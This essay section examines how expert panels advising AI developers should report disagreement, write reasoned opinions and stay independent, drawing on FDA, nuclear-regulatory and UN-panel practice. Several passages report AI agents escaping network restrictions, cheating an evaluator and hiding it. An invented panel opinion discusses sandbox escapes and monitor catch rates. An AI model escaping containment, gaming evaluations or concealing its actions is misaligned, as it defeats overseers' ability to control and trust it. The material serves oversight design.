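The panel could then write: "Our estimates ranged from 1% to 40%, and six of the nine were 5% or lower. Our disagreement is almost entirely about whether the monitor would catch an agent that hides its actions. Nobody has tested this with the new model. A convincing test result would move all our estimates close to either 1% or 41%." The obvious next step for the developer is to run that test, and it would be hard to justify going ahead without it.

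Members may disagree about questions that no experiment will settle before the decision, such as how far past models are a guide to new ones. In that case the panel should describe the competing assumptions and show what each one implies for the risk.

To get nine honest estimates, the chair has to collect them before the discussion. The reviewers of DeepMind's case wrote down their doubts separately for the same reason. Members can revise their estimates after hearing each other's arguments, and the panel can publish both sets. A large shift without any new argument would suggest that some members deferred to the others.

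### Voting at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long asked outside experts to vote. Its advisory committees discuss a drug or medical device in public and answer the agency's questions, often with a yes or no. The FDA then decides, and it doesn't have to follow the vote.

Members of FDA advisory committees used to vote one after another. In 2008 guidance, the FDA recommended simultaneous voting because earlier votes might influence later ones. Members now usually vote simultaneously by pressing a button. After the result appears, each member states their vote and reasons for the record. Urfalino and Costa, who studied the change, call this "secret-public voting" because the votes are secret while members cast them and public immediately afterwards.

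When panel members vote in turn, early mistakes can spread. Suppose each of nine experts would independently reach the right answer 70% of the time. There is a 9% chance that the first two are both wrong (0.3 × 0.3). If the other seven assume that two colleagues can't both be mistaken and follow them, the panel reaches a unanimous wrong answer. If all nine vote at once, the chance that they are all wrong is about 1 in 50,000. Real experts read the same documents and share some blind spots, so simultaneous voting would help less than this, but it still prevents the order of speaking from creating agreement.

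Newham and Midjord, in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2019), used the FDA's change of procedure to test whether members had followed earlier voters, and found evidence that they had. The change was not a controlled experiment, because Congress tightened members' conflict-of-interest rules in the same period and the committees were considering different products. The evidence is still good enough to justify a reform that costs almost nothing.

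Even when members vote simultaneously, whoever writes the question can decide the outcome by choosing the threshold. If the nine members above voted on whether the risk was at most 5%, the result would be 6–3 in favour. At a threshold of 2%, the same estimates would give a result of 5–4 against. The panel should therefore publish the exact question and who wrote it.

### Consensus texts and signed opinions

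A panel can negotiate a text that every member accepts. This is a good way to find common ground, and the search for acceptable wording can expose errors. But the easiest way to settle a disagreement is to make the wording vaguer. All the members of a nine-person panel could sign the sentence "the risk appears low but remains uncertain", even if one of them thought there was a 40% chance of a serious incident.

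Signed opinions preserve disagreement that a joint text leaves out. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the space shuttle Challenger, signed the main report and added a personal appendix about the shuttle's reliability. He wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. An average of the estimates would have hidden that the engineers, who worked most closely with the hardware, were the most worried.

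Feynman was famous enough to speak freely, but a younger researcher who hopes to work with the developer again may not want to sign a lone dissent. A panel can protect such members by publishing the reasons for a minority view without naming who holds it. Readers would then know less about the dissenter's expertise, but that is better than never hearing the argument.

For most decisions, a panel could combine these methods by stating what all its members accept, recording a simultaneous vote on the main question, and letting anyone who disagrees explain why in a separate opinion.

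### The UN panel's first two publications

The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research for governments and does not advise on any developer's decisions. Its mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and its first publications show that this is difficult.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) presented its preliminary report of July 2026 as a broad consensus, adding that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that this smoothed over the disagreements one would expect among forty experts. They asked the panel to explain what counts as consensus and how it handles minority positions. They also wanted it to present competing scientific views where no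 consensus exists, using calibrated language to show how strong the evidence is for each.

The critics misquoted the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". The actual wording allows members to disagree but doesn't show whether any of them did. It also seems to be standard wording, because *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, used almost the same sentence. Dignum was a member of that body. The objection still holds. If anything, readers learn even less about this panel's disagreements from a standard disclaimer than they would have from the misquoted version.

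The critics are less fair about the contents. In its chapter on the economy, the panel reports forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. It notes that experts in one large survey disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI would advance. It also lists questions it can't yet answer confidently, such as how much AI raises the risk of deliberately created pandemics. This is close to what the panel of nine should do.

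But these are disagreements among other researchers. The panel does not say where its own members differed, and its treatment of loss of control is much less precise. It warns in its executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no range of expert opinion and does not indicate what "may" means. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* explains how the UN chose the members but describes no procedure for votes or dissent. Lack of time may be part of the reason, since the members first met on 3 March and published the report on 1 July. Tucker and colleagues do not identify any dissent that the panel suppressed, and outsiders can't tell whether there was any.

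The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more careful about uncertainty in September, when it published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen in the future. The incident shows that agents got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, without a human directing the individual steps. The possible future development is that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop such systems.

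*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It explicitly warns against treating this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Developers could easily make this mistake, because "nobody can estimate the risk" sounds a lot like "there is no evidence of risk". Other panels should include the same warning.

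The panel's account of what caused the incident is more contestable. It acknowledged that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the brief treats the break-in mainly as a failure of alignment when it was a failure of corporate oversight. The outside investigators who went to OpenAI did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the panel had to rely on other research for that part of its explanation.

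Both explanations could be true, since an agent needs a reason to break out and a way to do it. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. But the explanations lead to different priorities. The panel could have set out the evidence for each and reported how its members were divided.

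The press release also contained the much bolder claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Common Dreams based its headline, *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, on this line. A panel that wants readers to notice its uncertainty has to state it in the sentences journalists are most likely to quote.

### Can a developer exploit visible dissent?

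A serious argument for keeping disagreements private is that developers can exploit them. Suppose eight members of a panel advise against releasing a model and one is in favour. If all the opinions are public, the developer can release the model and cite the one member who supported it, who may be a respected scientist. Tobacco companies used a handful of sympathetic experts in this way for decades to make settled science look doubtful. A single agreed text would at least give the developer no dissenting opinion to cite.

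Hiding the disagreement gives the developer a different advantage. If the panel of nine published only its median, the developer could announce that independent experts put the risk at 3%, and nobody outside could know that three of them had said 10% or more. A member who disagreed could correct the record only by breaking confidentiality. If the panel published every estimate, the developer could still quote the 3%, but a journalist or regulator could point to the higher estimates.

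Selective quotation is therefore easier to correct than concealment. The panel can also make selective quotation harder by stating the vote in the same sentence as its conclusion, as in "eight of nine members advise against release". The majority should also answer the dissent in writing. If the ninth member relies on a test that the other eight consider unsound, readers need to know why.

Keeping disagreement private is more reasonable early on. Members who are still working out their views should be able to change their minds without seeing their first thoughts in the press, and details of an unfixed vulnerability should stay confidential. Neither reason justifies hiding a disagreement that remains when the panel delivers its advice.

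A count can also mislead, because it gives every opinion the same weight. If eight members think a sandbox is secure but the ninth has found a way out, the sandbox is not secure, and the panel shouldn't report an 8–1 vote in favour. It should ask the other eight to try to reproduce the escape, and withhold any favourable opinion unless they show that it doesn't work.

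## What should a reasoned panel opinion contain?

A panel that publishes only its vote and each member's estimate tells readers little about why it reached its conclusion. Suppose it advises a company, by eight votes to one, to resume a training run, and two weeks later the company discovers that its monitoring system was off for a day. Readers who know only the vote can't tell whether the advice still stands, because they don't know whether the panel was relying on the monitoring.

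A reasoned opinion gives the panel's conclusion together with the evidence, steps and assumptions behind it. A panel can give a correct verdict without explaining it, so the opinion should let a reader trace each conclusion to its evidence, see what the panel assumed where evidence was lacking, and tell which new finding would reverse the advice.

### Letters on reactor safety

The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) has written opinions on nuclear reactors since the 1950s. Its members, up to 15 technical experts, advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which makes the final licensing decisions. Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, trace the committee's practice of making its reports public to a dispute in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The committee wrote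 in an internal report that the application lacked the information needed to determine whether the reactor could operate safely. The government issued a conditional construction permit anyway. A year later, Congress required the committee to review every application for a commercial plant and to make its reports public, except for classified material.

ACRS (2024) tells its members that the committee speaks only through its letters. A letter is usually 200 to 350 lines long. It opens with what the committee reviewed and when, then gives numbered conclusions, background, a technical discussion and a summary. Members edit the text line by line, and NRC staff and the applicant may correct only factual errors. A member who disagrees with a major point can attach "added comments".

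One letter from September 2025 concerns the Palisades plant in Michigan, which had shut down permanently in 2022. Its owner, Holtec, was the first company to seek permission to restart a reactor after a permanent shutdown. The main worry in ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Reauthorization of Power Operations* (2025) is the steam generators, where thin tubes separate the reactor's radioactive water from the water that becomes steam. Inspections had found that 1,032 of the 16,438 tubes, or about 6%, were degraded. The committee explained that deferred maintenance and uncontrolled water chemistry during the shutdown might have made cracking more common. It concluded that Holtec's forthcoming assessment of the tubes had to allow for this when setting the date of the next inspection.

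An engineer can follow that reasoning and look up the 30 references by catalogue number. But the references may not lead to the raw evidence. Beyond Nuclear (2025), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, had complained twelve days earlier that only two public documents described the condition of the tubes. One of them, notes from a discussion between Holtec and the NRC, appears to be among the committee's references.

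The committee handled its assumptions less well. Holtec had not yet issued the tube assessment, but the committee wrote that the NRC staff's review "will confirm" that the assessment took the uncertainty into account. The committee could not have known this in advance. A clearer statement would have been, "We have not seen this assessment, and our conclusion about the tubes depends on it."

The committee also did not make clear what would have changed its mind. It asked inspectors to scrutinise any sign of increased leakage and promised to follow the restart to check that its conclusions remained valid. But it did not say what level of leakage would lead it to withdraw those conclusions, or set a date for reviewing them. In November, ACRS (2025) recorded in its minutes that it had moved its discussion of the tube assessment to December.

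By then, outsiders were disputing the statistical standard Holtec had used. Holtec had concluded that the tubes would hold for one 18-month cycle, based on 95% probability at 50% confidence. Blind (2025), in *Comment on Holtec's Use of 95/50 Probability Criteria*, objected that the industry more often uses 95% probability at 95% confidence. Roughly, 50% confidence means the true probability is as likely to be below 95% as above it. Whether or not Blind is right about normal practice, he could object only because he knew which standard Holtec had used.

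No member added separate comments to the Palisades letter. Beyond Nuclear's *ZOMBIE NUKES?!* (2025) accused the committee of "capitulating" on concerns that at least one member had recently expressed. That seems too harsh, since two of the letter's six conclusions deal with the tubes. But readers can't tell whether the member was persuaded or just chose not to comment separately.

### The parts of an opinion

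A panel advising on frontier AI could copy much of the ACRS format, but it would need to add the options it considered and an expiry date.

A reasoned opinion should begin with the exact question the panel was asked and who asked it. In November 2025, ACRS reviewed plans for a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and its letter quotes the law that required the review. The Palisades letter contains no comparable statement, so readers have to work out whether the committee was judging the plant, the NRC's process or both. A company can also ask too narrow a question. The answer to "Have we fixed the flaw?" may be reassuring even if the training run should stay paused for other reasons. If the panel changes the question, it should publish both versions.

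The opinion should next list the options the panel considered, because advice to resume means little unless readers know what the panel compared it with. A company may offer a choice between resuming a run immediately and cancelling it, even though it could also resume with fewer tools or return to an earlier version of the model. The panel should say which options it added and why it rejected those it did not recommend.

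The scope statement gives the system version, the material and the period that the opinion covers. ACRS wrote in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025) for Kemmerer that it had reviewed "selected portions" of the NRC staff's safety evaluation, and it listed the novel features it had concentrated on. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research has promised that its reports on its work at OpenAI will include the questions it couldn't assess.

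The panel then gives a finding on each claim, states the grade of evidence behind it, and explains how the findings lead to the advice. The Kemmerer letter does this well on one contested point. The reactor's containment would be allowed to leak more than those of earlier sodium-cooled designs, but ACRS expected a lower overall risk because of other safety improvements, which it listed in an appendix. A reader who doubts those improvements can see that the conclusion about overall risk is also in doubt.

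Conditions should be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company has met them. According to Bowen and colleagues, ACRS wrote in 1959 that it could not consider a novel reactor at Piqua to be "without undue public hazard" unless the site had a more substantial containment system. The applicant accepted the recommendation. A vaguer condition, such as "continue to strengthen containment", would have achieved much less, though it would have been much easier to accept.

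A panel's opinion will leave some questions open. For the Kemmerer reactor, ACRS supported a construction permit but left several questions for the operating licence, including sodium fires and the reliability of passive cooling. It called the heat exchanger between the sodium and the molten salt one of the least mature parts of the plant. Postponing these questions was reasonable because a reactor under construction has no nuclear reaction to control. An AI model, however, can act during training, as OpenAI's research model did in September, so a panel can postpone questions about release but not about containment.

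Finally, the opinion needs an expiry date and a list of events that void it earlier. The date covers gradual change, such as a model becoming more capable as training continues, while the list covers sudden changes, such as a new tool or a failed safeguard.

### An imagined opinion

The following opinion is invented, as are the company, the panel and all the figures.

> **Opinion on resuming the paused training run, 5 June**
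>
> **Question.** The company's head of safety asked us whether the repaired sandbox is secure. With her agreement, we widened the question to whether the company should resume the run. It paused the run on 4 May, after the model reached the internet through a server that supplies software packages.
>
> **Advice.** The company should resume the run for up to 28 days, on the conditions below. Six of us support this and one does not.
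>
> **Options.** The company proposed to resume with the package server repaired and connected. We also considered resuming without the server, returning to an earlier version of the model, and staying paused. An earlier version would face the same sandbox, so this would gain little.
>
> **Scope.** We examined the sandbox as it stood on 29 May and the model as it stood on 4 May. Our evidence ends on 2 June. We did not consider using the model inside the company or releasing it.
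>
> **Findings.**
> - *The model cannot leave the sandbox.* This is well supported. Our testers attacked the repaired sandbox for five days and found no way out. They had found the original flaw in the old sandbox within two days, without knowing about it beforehand.
> - *If the model gets out, the monitor will stop the run.* This is partly supported. We read the company's summary of 200 simulated escapes, of which the monitor caught 188.
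> - *Training has not rewarded attempts to escape.* We have no view on this. We asked for the reward records, and the company refused.
>
> **Reasoning.** Without the reward records, we assumed that the model will look for a way out. Our advice therefore depends mainly on the sandbox. The monitor can limit the damage from an escape but cannot prevent one. Six of us put the chance that the model reaches the internet within 28 days at between 1% and 4%, and the seventh put it at 15%. The company accepts a risk of up to 5%. We used that limit without judging whether it is right.
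>
> **Conditions.** Before resuming, the company must repeat the monitor test with one of us present, and the monitor must catch at least 180 of 200 escapes. During the run, the package server must stay disconnected, and the company must attack the sandbox every week using the latest version of the model.
>
> **Dissent.** One member would wait for the reward records. She argues that if training rewards escape attempts, the model will get better at them every week. We attach her full reasons.
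>
> **Left open.** We do not know whether the model is trying to escape, or whether the monitor would recognise an unfamiliar kind of escape.
>
> **Expiry.** This advice ends 28 days after the run resumes, and no later than 15 July. It ends immediately if anyone finds a way out of the sandbox, or if the company changes the sandbox, gives the model a new tool or breaks a condition.
>
> **Annex.** A confidential annex describes our attacks on the sandbox. The company's board has a copy. All our conclusions appear above.

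The detail about the old sandbox is there because finding no flaws is stronger evidence when the testers are good at finding them. Suppose the panel initially thought there was a 20% chance that the repaired sandbox still had a flaw. If its testers would find such a flaw four times out of five, their failure to find one lowers the chance to about 5%. If they would find it only one time in five, the chance falls only to about 17%.

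### The same advice in three sentences

The panel could have published this endorsement instead:

> We reviewed the company's safeguards for its paused training run. We found no way for the model to reach the internet. We support resuming the run.

All three sentences are consistent with the full opinion, but they leave out most of what a reader needs.

| Endorsement | What it hides |
|---|---|
| "We have reviewed the company's safeguards for its paused training run." | The panel tested the sandbox itself but read only a summary of the monitor tests. The company refused to supply the reward records. |
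| "We found no way for the model to reach the internet." | The search lasted five days and covered one version of the sandbox. Six members still saw a 1–4% chance of an escape, and one saw a 15% chance. |
| "We support resuming the run." | One member disagreed. The others supported resuming only after a further test, without the package server and for at most 28 days. The company chose the limit on acceptable risk. |

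The endorsement also omits the panel's best evidence, which is that the testers had found the original flaw unaided. That is the main reason to take their later failure seriously.

If the monitor catches only 170 escapes in the repeated test, anyone with the full opinion would know that the company should not resume, while someone with only the endorsement would have no reason to think the result affected the panel's advice. The same would be true if the company gave the model a new tool ten days into the run.

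### Openness rules for government advisers

Britain and the United States both have general rules on how outside experts should advise government. Neither set binds a panel that a private AI developer convenes, but both are useful models.

The UK's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) describes such committees as helping departments to obtain and interpret scientific information and to judge its relevance. It calls for openness from the sponsoring organisation as well as the committee. For an AI panel, this would mean that the company reveals which options it is considering and when it plans to decide. Otherwise, the panel might answer a question that the company has already settled. The UK's *Good practice guidelines for science advisory committees* also call for publishing the evidence and analysis as soon as possible.

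The US Federal Advisory Committee Act deals more with meetings and records. The U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) requires committees to meet in public, normally with advance notice, and to let interested people attend and submit statements. The public can inspect working papers, drafts and final reports, subject to the exemptions in freedom of information law. The Digital Media Law Project's *Access to Federal Advisory Committee Meetings* explains that people can inspect these records before or during the meeting without a formal information request. The government has about 1,000 such committees in a given year, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, an overview by ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure.

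Access to records doesn't guarantee a reasoned opinion. A committee could publish hundreds of pages of transcripts and still end with a one-line recommendation, leaving readers to guess which arguments decided it. The rules also work badly if a separate group does the real analysis. *The Federal Advisory Committee System*, an older assessment of the Act, described advisory committees that met openly but used assessments from study panels that kept no minutes and did not release their working papers. If an AI panel delegates testing to a smaller group, it should publish that group's methods and reasons along with its own.

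### Secrecy, candour and speed

A company could reasonably object that a detailed opinion could help attackers by describing a monitor's weaknesses before they are fixed, or help competitors by revealing trade secrets such as training methods. The panel can solve much of this problem by putting those details in a confidential annex, provided it discloses in the public opinion that the annex exists, who has it and which conclusions depend on it. ACRS does part of this in the Kemmerer letter, where the references list public and non-public versions of two documents side by side.

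An annex works best for details of method. Readers of the imagined opinion can understand why the testers' failure matters without knowing how they attacked the sandbox, but they would be much worse off if the annex contained the main reason for the advice. In its review of another reactor project, ACRS (2025) wrote that the reactor's principal design criteria were "foundational" to its safety and should therefore be available to the public in a non-proprietary form. An AI panel should likewise keep its central safety claims out of the annex, even if the supporting code and data have to stay there.

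If a weakness is too dangerous to mention even in general terms, the panel can delay publishing its opinion until the company has fixed the weakness. If the panel advises against proceeding, it should still publish that advice in the meantime, because "stay paused" gives an attacker very little help.

Publicity might also make members less candid, especially about a company's staff. The usual compromise is to deliberate in private and publish the reasons. ACRS recently did something close to this when its subcommittees held closed discussions with NRC staff for about six months on a broad revision of the licensing rules. ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (July 2026) then set out the committee's views on five topics. The committee supported the changes overall but warned that their breadth and speed could produce contradictions,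 and it listed several. The private discussions did not prevent frank criticism, though outsiders can't know whether members voiced stronger doubts in private.

An earlier episode suggests that panel members can hold back for reasons other than publicity. In 2022, ACRS was advising on new licensing rules known as Part 53. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Former Nuclear Regulator Expresses Concerns with Preliminary 10 CFR Part 53*, members removed language endorsing the rules from their letter, but also removed many of their stronger reservations because "the train has left the station". The Institute is an advocacy group that considered the draft rules too prescriptive, so it had a reason to emphasise the reservations. If its account is right, members held back because they thought it was too late to change anything. Meeting in private would not have changed that belief, and would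 have made it harder for outsiders to discover the deleted reservations.

A panel that deliberates in private should publish a short list of the serious concerns its members raised, without naming who raised them, and explain how it resolved each one. Members could then speak freely without fearing that the panel would edit out an inconvenient objection.

The objection about speed is harder to answer. ACRS reviews took about 3 to 11% of the total licensing time for past reactors, according to Bowen and colleagues, who consider the reviews valuable. In a three-year process, that is about one to four months. But OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an incident in September, The Straits Times reported, so 11% of its pause would have been about three days at most. That is too short for a panel to carry out even the imagined five-day attack on the sandbox.

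A panel can save time by reviewing less and saying so in its opinion. ACRS (2025) cut its planned meetings on Kemmerer from seven to three so that the NRC could meet its schedule, and the resulting letter concentrated on the reactor's novel features. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Congress could let the committee decline unnecessary reviews, particularly of designs the NRC has already approved. An AI panel could similarly skip reviewing a safeguard it had recently tested, provided that neither the safeguard nor the model had changed much. During training, however, the model will often have changed too much for the panel to do this.

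The panel can also issue an interim opinion. ACRS did this repeatedly while the NRC was drafting Part 53. Its *Fourth Interim Letter on 10 CFR Part 53 Rulemaking Language* (2022) is labeled interim in the title and refers to earlier letters from 2020 and 2021. When ACRS (2022) reviewed the complete package that November, it called the rules "adequate to solicit public comments" and noted that one of the two frameworks was still evolving, so readers could see that it was supporting only the next step. The Palisades letter was in effect an interim opinion on the tubes, because the crucial assessment was still to come, but the committee did not label it as one.

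The Part 53 episode suggests that early letters do not guarantee that the final one will arrive in time to matter. The danger is greater in AI, where a model could escape before the panel finishes its work. An interim opinion should therefore support only steps that the company can reverse, and for no longer than the panel needs to complete its review. In the imagined case, the panel might have written on 22 May, "Stay paused. We have not finished testing the sandbox and expect to advise by 5 June." If the company could not wait, the panel could have supported a shorter run without any of the model's tools, but only with enough evidence that such a run was safe.

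## What makes a panel independent enough for its advice to carry weight?

A panel can explain its reasoning clearly and still lean towards the answer the company hoped for. Readers can judge this risk by checking who appoints and removes members, who pays them, who sets the question, who controls publication, and what members may earn from the industry before and after they serve. Any of these can bias the advice even if every member is honest.

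A company can bias a panel by choosing its members. Suppose a large pool of qualified experts is evenly split over whether the company should release a model. A panel of nine drawn at random from that pool has a 50% chance of a majority opposing release. If the company fills the seats, and each is twice as likely to go to a supporter as to an opponent, the chance falls to about 14%. This can happen even if the company never asks candidates for their opinions, because it may prefer people it has found easy to work with. The power to remove members can also make a panel less critical, since members who could lose their seats after one critical opinion may object only in the worst cases.

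The hope of being hired again may influence panel members more than the fee for their current work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

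Whoever sets the panel's question can shape the answer by choosing the threshold or leaving out an option. If the company controls publication, it can affect the report even before it deletes anything, because panel members who expect an argument over a sentence may soften it in the first draft.

Members' other financial interests can easily outweigh their fee. If a member owns $1 million of the developer's shares and advice to delay a release would cut their value by 3%, giving that advice would cost her $30,000. A member who owns shares in a rival has the opposite incentive. Future jobs are harder to check because a member may hope for an offer that nobody has made yet. Psychologists cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If the same is true of panel members, their promises to be objective provide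 little assurance.

### The trial with environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on correcting such incentives comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator. The plants in the trial chose and paid their own private auditors. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Despite these safeguards, plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), well below the cost of taking the measurements.

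The two-year trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
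- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same plants, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not due to better auditors.

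In a survey about six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants outside it. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

The researchers introduced all four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also think the parts depend on each other. For example, higher pay without checks would leave auditors free to take both the pay and a bribe.

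#### How much of this applies to AI?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and frontier AI differs in several ways. The engineers in Gujarat could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, but nobody can check a judgement that a model is safe to release by repeating a measurement. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, while OpenAI's first round of embedded assessments used four organisations with different specialisms. Random assignment achieves little if only one candidate can do the job. The regulator in Gujarat could also close a plant or have its electricity cut off, whereas a developer that receives more truthful advice may still ignore it.

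The size of the effect in Gujarat is a poor guide to AI evaluation, because many auditors there had probably not taken all their measurements, and there is no evidence of anything so crude among the main AI evaluators.

Several developers could pay into a fund run by an outside body, which would choose panel members and set their fees. The body could also have someone repeat a random fifth of a panel's factual checks, such as its reading of a set of logs. If a reviewer had been careless in ten of these checks, there would be about an 89% chance that the repeats covered at least one of them. Even with a central fund, evaluators would still need a developer's permission to come back, so the outside body would have to control access to the next review as well.

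### The dispute over the UN panel

Much of the 2026 argument about the UN's scientific panel on AI concerned what outsiders could check. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, issued an open call for candidates in October 2025 and later proposed the 40 members, whom member states then appointed. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that he called the panel "fully independent". Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reports that its members include a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft. Members serve in a personal capacity for fixed three-year terms, which give them some protection against removal. But a panel that includes employees of AI developers is not fully independent of the industry in the ordinary sense.

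Tucker and colleagues acknowledged that the panel had named its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. They objected that it had not disclosed how much each gave, how much of that was money rather than help in kind, what conditions applied, or what interests individual members had. They added that none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

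Other scientific bodies go further. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of members' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish individual declarations and set up a committee that can exclude members from particular topics. They also want it to pool donations so that no government's money pays for a particular report.

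The gap goes back to the panel's founding. Tony Oweke explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution that left open how the panel would set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a meeting of all member states sets these rules, including conflict-of-interest policy. Doing the same would not automatically make the AI panel more independent, since governments have interests too. Tucker and colleagues consider line-by-line government approval of summaries the IPCC's most serious independence problem.

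In September, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article's headline, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The article strengthens the case for fuller disclosure, but it does not show that a donor changed anything the panel wrote.

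The panel's publications don't settle whether it is independent. Its September brief on the Hugging Face break-in warned of a possible loss of control, which a nervous investor would be unlikely to want, but critics thought the brief went too easy on OpenAI. Anyone who already suspects the panel can find sentences in its publications to support that suspicion. The amount and conditions of each donation would be much better evidence.

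### How three evaluators protect their independence

Transluce, METR and Apollo Research all assess OpenAI but have different rules about money. The table uses Transluce's terms for its OpenAI pilot, METR's summary of its policies and Apollo's published norms. Transluce and METR also have fuller policies, so a dash means only that the document used here does not address the point.

| | Transluce | METR | Apollo Research |
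|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by developers | None for the pilot; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | None for risk assessments; developers provide free use of models | Fair market rate, never dependent on the outcome |
| Other money from the industry | — | No funding from AI companies or donations from frontier companies' employees | No separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates |
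| Shares and other financial interests | OpenAI can screen staff for conflicts | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Staff with a financial interest take no part in that evaluation |
| Later jobs with a developer | — | — | — |

Apollo's approach looks the least independent because Apollo generally asks its clients to pay. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in more established industries. The Gujarat trial partly supports this, since cheap audits there were often worthless. But the trial also stopped auditors' pay from depending on the client's goodwill, which Apollo's rules do only in part. They prevent a client from paying more for a good result, but not from hiring a different evaluator next time.

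METR avoids the problem by relying mostly on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone employed at a frontier AI company. It still accepts substantial free use of models, a valuable benefit that a developer could withdraw.

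A compromise is to cap this income. FAR.AI, another safety research group, limits revenue from AI developers to 10% of its total, according to *We are committed to transparency*. If a developer took its business elsewhere after a critical report, FAR.AI would lose at most a tenth of its revenue.

Shares can be hard to get rid of, even for someone who wants to. Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who held equity in the company, said that OpenAI offered only occasional chances to sell and did not let her give her shares away. In 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity, and she later sold. A panel should therefore ask former employees whether they still hold shares and when they could sell them. Those who still hold shares should not vote on advice about that company.

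Later employment is the largest gap in panel independence, and people often move between AI developers and the organisations that evaluate them. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo in 2023 and later worked at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang worked at OpenAI, led a team at UK AISI and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Nothing suggests that either softened an assessment to get a job. It would still help if members agreed not to take work from a developer for a year after advising on its model, and to step aside as soon as they begin discussing a job with it. Giving up offers from the field's main employers for a year is a real sacrifice, so the panel may have to compensate them.

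### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Outside advisers also depend on employees who are willing to speak to them. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak, who was its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, including in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

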